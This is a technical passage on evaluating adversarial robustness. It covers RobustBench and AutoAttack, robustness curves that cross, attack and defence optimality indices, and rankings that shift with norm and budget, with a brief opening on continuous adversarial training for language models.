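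Perturbing embeddings can still be useful in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) builds on continuous adversarial training, which uses gradients to perturb embeddings because searching for harmful prompts during training takes a lot of compute. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason this might protect against attacks on the input itself. In a simplified model that learns from examples in its prompt, training with a larger embedding radius lowers an upper bound on the error under such attacks. This does not prove that a small radius leaves the model vulnerable, which would require a lower bound on the error, and neither bound would show how a full-sized language model responds to real prompts.

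The bound also depends on the embedding matrix. According to the analysis, the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) should be neither too large nor too small. The same radius can therefore represent different amounts of change in two models. If one model's embeddings are all twice as large as another's, and its next layer halves them, the two models give identical outputs, but a radius of 0.002 covers half as large a fraction of the distance between tokens in the first model.

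## Re-ranking public robust models across budgets and norms

Researchers usually compare robust image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Each of its rankings uses one norm and one budget, so a model's rank may change under a different norm or budget. Scionis and colleagues measured how much ranks change by testing 30 public models in four norms over a wide range of budgets.

### How RobustBench ranks models

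RobustBench sorts models by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack it accepts has found. Its standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn. Each attack receives only the images that the earlier ones failed on:

- APGD with the usual loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- APGD with a loss that divides one difference between class scores by another;
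- FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which, like DeepFool, repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and looks for the nearest point on it;
- Square, a gradient-free attack that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

The second loss is a ratio, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. This helps against networks with inflated scores, such as the one from Atzmon and colleagues. AutoAttack also has no settings to tune, so a researcher can't make a defence look better by configuring the attack badly.

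A fixed test may favour defences that happen to defeat it. RobustBench therefore excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop to classify an image, since these features usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. It also accepts results from attacks that outside researchers have adapted to a particular model. The paper behind the leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020), presents these results as a complement to AutoAttack.

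On its late-2020 leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, RobustBench marked five models whose papers had reported lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack measured. The largest difference was 0.06 percentage points, so AutoAttack was about as strong on these models as the attacks used in their papers. LLR ranked 21st on the leaderboard and CURE 35th. Four other defences had robust accuracy below 2%.

### The best scores in 2026

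*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of all 186 models on RobustBench's four main rankings. The table gives the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in each ranking as of July 2026.

| Ranking | Models | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Same model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
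| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 scores were 65.87% in ℓ∞ and 80.53% in ℓ2. The newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024, so the leaderboard had gone about two years without a new entry. Of the 186 entries, 166 are for ℓ∞, and none of the four rankings uses ℓ1 or ℓ0.

All four models in the table use MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues. It adds an operator to an already robust network to remove small deviations of the internal features from their average. This resembles rounding pixel values, which can hide the gradient from an attacker.

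There is evidence of this on CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists the MeanSparse model's accuracy as 44.78% under AutoAttack, but its "best known" accuracy as 42.25%. The lower figure comes from APGD combined with the workaround that Athalye and colleagues used against steps without a usable derivative. The original network, to which Amini and colleagues added the MeanSparse operator, has a best known accuracy of 42.66%, so it ranks first and the MeanSparse model second. The operator's apparent gain of 2.1 points under AutoAttack therefore disappears under the adapted attack. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet records rely on the same operator and may also be a few points too high.

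### Curves that cross

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy ρ(ε) against the budget ε, and it never rises as the budget grows. The numbers below are minimal ℓ2 distortions for two invented models, each tested on five images.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Counting the images whose distortion exceeds each budget gives points on the two curves.

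| Budget | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

At the usual budget of 0.5, model A's robust accuracy is 20 points higher than model B's. The two are equal at 0.6, and at a budget of 1 model A has no robust accuracy left, while model B still has 40%. A leaderboard's ranking of the two would therefore depend on the budget it used, even if its measurements were all correct.

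Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing results at a single budget with such curves. They plotted error instead of accuracy, so their curves rise. They also examined how changing the norm affects the curve. For a linear classifier, the distances in two norms have the same ratio for every image, so changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. The change can still reverse the ranking of two linear classifiers, as it does for the dense and sparse ones, because each has its own ratio.

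When the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates the points above the parabola x₂ = x₁² from those below it. The points (0, −1) and (1.21, −0.46) are both at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the parabola, but their ℓ∞ distances are 1 and 0.71, and their ℓ1 distances are 1 and 1.41. If every test point were at an ℓ2 distance of 1, all of them would fail at the same ℓ2 budget but at different ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets. The paper concluded that linear classifiers are too simple to show all the effects of the choice of norm.

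Robustness in ℓ∞ guarantees robustness in the other norms at the same numerical budget, because the ℓ∞ ball contains the others. This guarantee is seldom useful, since the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers an ℓ2 budget of only 0.031.

### Scoring the attacks

AutoAttack works within a fixed budget, so tracing a curve with it requires a separate run at each budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, so one run gives a distance for every image and therefore the whole curve. Scionis and colleagues used seven such attacks, not all of which work in every norm. Their own version of APGD, one of the seven, starts from the distance that the linear formula predicts (the lead divided by the dual norm of the gradient), then shrinks the ball after each success and enlarges it after each failure.

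For each image, Scionis and colleagues keep the smallest distance that any of the attacks finds. They call the curve drawn from these distances the attack frontier. A single attack's curve can't fall below the frontier, and the closer it comes, the better the attack. The Attack Optimality Index expresses this as

AOI = ( ρ(0)·ε_min − A ) / ( ρ(0)·ε_min − A* ),

where ρ(0) is the accuracy without an attack, ε_min is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas up to ε_min under the attack's curve and the frontier. An attack that matches the frontier scores 1.

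The area under a robustness curve is the average distance over the test images, with 0 for images the model already gets wrong. For A, any distance above ε_min counts as ε_min. The index is therefore easy to work out by hand. For example, if five images have frontier distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and an attack finds the same distances except on the third image, where it finds 0.7 instead of 0.3, then ρ(0) is 0.8, ε_min is 0.9, A is 0.46 and A* is 0.38, so the index is 0.26/0.34, or 76%.

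If the last image has a distance of 3 instead of 0.9, and the attack again finds it correctly, the index rises to 95% even though the attack makes the same mistake on the third image. One very robust image sets ε_min and can make all attacks look closer to the frontier. Even with an index of 95%, the measured accuracy can therefore differ from the best estimate by more than a few points.

The index comes from AttackBench, a benchmark of attacks that Cinà, Pintor and colleagues summarise in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025). They ran 102 attacks against nine networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same limit on queries (forward or backward passes through the network) for each attack. Only a few attacks, including APGD and the ℓ2 attack DDN, were consistently close to the frontier.

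The software mattered as much as the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with the code in the public library AdvLib and 26% with the code in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Some implementations crashed under certain conditions. Many libraries also return the last perturbation an attack tried, while AttackBench keeps the best one. An evaluator can therefore report using a strong attack, unknowingly run a weak version of it, and overestimate a model's robustness.

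### Ensembles with a limit on queries

Running every attack in the pool on every new model would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller ensembles, limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, that keep the best distance found for each image. They started with no attacks and repeatedly made the addition that raised the average index most per extra query. For example, a gain of 0.3 points for 200 queries is better than a gain of 0.5 points for 500. An addition could be a new attack, a longer run of a chosen attack, a random restart or a search aimed at a particular wrong class. The resulting 4,000-query ensemble for ℓ2 divides its queries among three attacks and their restarts.

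They chose the ensembles on 17 of the 30 models and tested them on the other 13, using 1,000 images per model. The table shows how many of these 13 models the ensemble attacked at least as strongly as AutoAttack did. The usual budgets are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Usual budget only, 12,000 queries |
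|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The ℓ2 result is the clearest. At the usual budgets, the 12,000-query ensemble's accuracy estimates were on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, where AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% and the ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. AutoAttack's estimate for that model was almost a third too high, though its index of 93.67% gave little indication of this.

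In ℓ∞, AutoAttack is still the stronger test at the usual budgets, by 0.2 points on average. The ensembles do better on whole curves partly because Scionis and colleagues selected them for that. They also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the results with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Comparing at a single budget favors AutoAttack, which was built for that purpose.

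AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, so it uses few queries on fragile models and many on robust ones. At the usual ℓ1 budgets, it used at most 3,682 queries per image on the 13 models, less than a third of what the largest ensemble used. In ℓ2, it used up to 7,006, while the smallest ensemble used 4,000 and was usually stronger.

The query limits are nested, so an evaluator can begin with 4,000 queries and continue only if necessary. Extra queries can only lower a model's curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established model's curve after 12,000, further queries with these ensembles cannot put the new model ahead. That does not prove that the established model is more robust, because an attack outside the pool might lower the established model's curve.

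### Rankings that depend on the budget

Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞.

Some of this reordering is unsurprising, because robust accuracy becomes clean accuracy as the budget approaches zero, and the most robust models are often not the most accurate on clean images. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that changed order in ℓ∞ solely above the usual budget. Much of the reordering in ℓ∞ probably happens at smaller budgets, so it is weaker evidence that the leaderboard ranks the wrong model first for a stronger attacker.

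On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, the accuracy curves of two networks cross above the usual budget of 0.5. Maini and colleagues trained one against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and Wang and colleagues trained the other against ℓ∞ attacks. At a budget of 0.5, the 12,000-query ensemble left Maini and colleagues' network with 58.9% accuracy and Wang and colleagues' with 70.3%. But Maini and colleagues' network loses accuracy more slowly as the budget grows, and its average distance is slightly larger.

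To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues introduced the defence frontier. For each image, it takes the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves against the ensemble. The Defense Optimality Index of a model is

DOI = (area under the model's curve) / (area under the defence frontier).

In the invented example, the frontier distances are 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6, and average 0.94. Model A scores 0.6/0.94, or 64%, and model B scores 85%. The frontier combines A's results on the first two images with B's on the other three, so no single model has to match it.

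### Rankings that depend on the norm

The DOI rankings differ greatly between norms. The table gives the places of six of the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |
| ℓ1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 19th | 16th | 13th | 9th |
| ℓ∞ (leader in ℓ∞) | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |
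| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ (Maini and colleagues) | 2nd | 3rd | 7th | 15th |

The two ResNet-18 models are from the same research group, so the norm used in training probably explains much of the difference between them. The leader in ℓ∞ kept 66.7% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget but only 7.8% at the usual ℓ1 budget, so its union accuracy cannot exceed 7.8%.

The ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 is more balanced, with 43.6% in ℓ1, 77.1% in ℓ2 and 44.0% in ℓ∞. Maini and colleagues' network, trained for all three norms, has 40.3%, 58.9% and 36.0%. Scionis and colleagues do not report union accuracy, which could be well below the lowest of the three figures. Maini and colleagues' network also dates from 2019, while the ResNet-18 is later and had a different training recipe. Even so, training against several norms does not guarantee a better result in each than training well against one.

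A model's rank also depends on which other models are included. Twelve of the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and 11 of them fill the first 11 places in the ℓ∞ ranking. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 is 12th. It would rank higher with the same robustness if the pool included fewer of those 11 models.

On ImageNet the rankings are more alike, with the same three models among the top four in every norm. However, all ten models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so differences in training norm could not have affected the rankings. Two models with almost the same accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget, 45.3% and 46.1%, still differ widely in the other norms. The first has 4.8% accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget and 8.1% in ℓ1, while the second has 25.6% and 36.1%. The second is a vision transformer, which may partly explain the gap.

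Accuracies in different norms are not directly comparable because they depend on the chosen budgets as well as the model. Bunzel describes an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 as a weaker threat than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the results for several models are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues' network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks but kept more accuracy in ℓ2 (70.3%) than in ℓ∞ (67.8%). The order is reversed on ImageNet, where the usual budgets are 3 in ℓ2 and 4/255 in ℓ∞. The model from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues kept 15.5% accuracy in ℓ2 and 54.1% in ℓ∞.

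### What the new rankings assume

The attack frontier reflects only the attacks in its pool. An index of 100% means that no other attack in the pool did better, but the whole pool could still be far from the true minimum. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that all their attacks use gradients and so cannot faithfully evaluate a model that masks its gradients. On the MNIST network with threshold filters, for example, every attack in such a pool might miss the same nearby adversarial examples. AutoAttack partly addresses this by including Square, which does not use gradients.

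The defence frontier depends on which models are in the pool. Adding a very robust model lowers the other models' scores but doesn't change their order, because every model's area is divided by the same number. With the test images fixed, the order can change only if the measured distances change.

The greater difficulty is that an area still involves a choice of budgets. It gives equal weight to every budget from zero to the one at which the last image fails on the defence frontier. In the invented example, model B wins because of its large distances on three images. If no realistic attacker could exceed a budget of 0.5, the relevant area would stop there, and model A would win by 0.48 to 0.36. The full area may also include budgets large enough to change what an image shows, where keeping the same label is no longer desirable.

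An evaluator could limit the range of budgets or give some more weight, but that would bring back the choice the index was meant to remove. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider where on the curve robustness matters for their purpose. The index is best read alongside the curve, as a summary of the average distance.

### Checks for a claim about robustness

A claim that a model is robust in some norm can fail in several ways, and no single test reveals them all.

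| Check | Error it can catch | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in several norms | The model resists only the kind of change used in its training | Rotations, fog and other changes that these norms measure badly |
| The whole robustness curve | The model leads only near the chosen budget | A weak attack, which raises the whole curve |
| Stronger attacks, with more steps, restarts and target classes | The search stopped before it found nearby adversarial examples | Examples to which no gradient leads |
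| A gradient-free attack | The model masks its gradients | Examples that a slow, random search does not reach |
| A measure of local linearity over the ball | The distance grew because a more curved loss defeated the attack, not because the loss became flatter | Rare directions in which the loss bends sharply |
| A certified bound | Every attack missed an adversarial example | Robust images for which the method finds no proof |

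Before any of these, an evaluator should test the attack's code on a model with a known result. Cinà and colleagues' figures for APGD show how much a faulty or badly configured implementation can miss. For an unusual defence, the evaluator should also adapt the stronger attack to the defence's design, as the MeanSparse result on CIFAR-100 shows.

Pan applied the gradient-free check to networks trained with weight resets, and FAB and Square found no adversarial examples that APGD had missed. Pan calls this result consistent with the absence of gradient masking. The check can't support a much stronger conclusion, because Square might have failed for other reasons. *Auto-ART* automates a similar comparison between attacks with and without access to the model's internals, using a difference of 0.15 as its threshold. A threshold makes the check easy to repeat, but a small difference can also mean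 that both attacks are weak.

Comparing robustness across norms requires equally strong attacks in each norm. *Auto-ART* used three attacks in ℓ∞ and two in ℓ2, but only EAD in ℓ1. Its finding that ℓ∞-trained models are weakest in ℓ1 holds despite this imbalance, because a stronger ℓ1 attack could only lower their measured ℓ1 robustness. If the models had seemed most robust in ℓ1, the use of a single attack could have explained the result.

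Reporting certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack shows how uncertain the true robust accuracy is, as it did for MMR-Universal. But most large networks have no certified bounds available, and RobustBench ranks models by accuracy under attack.
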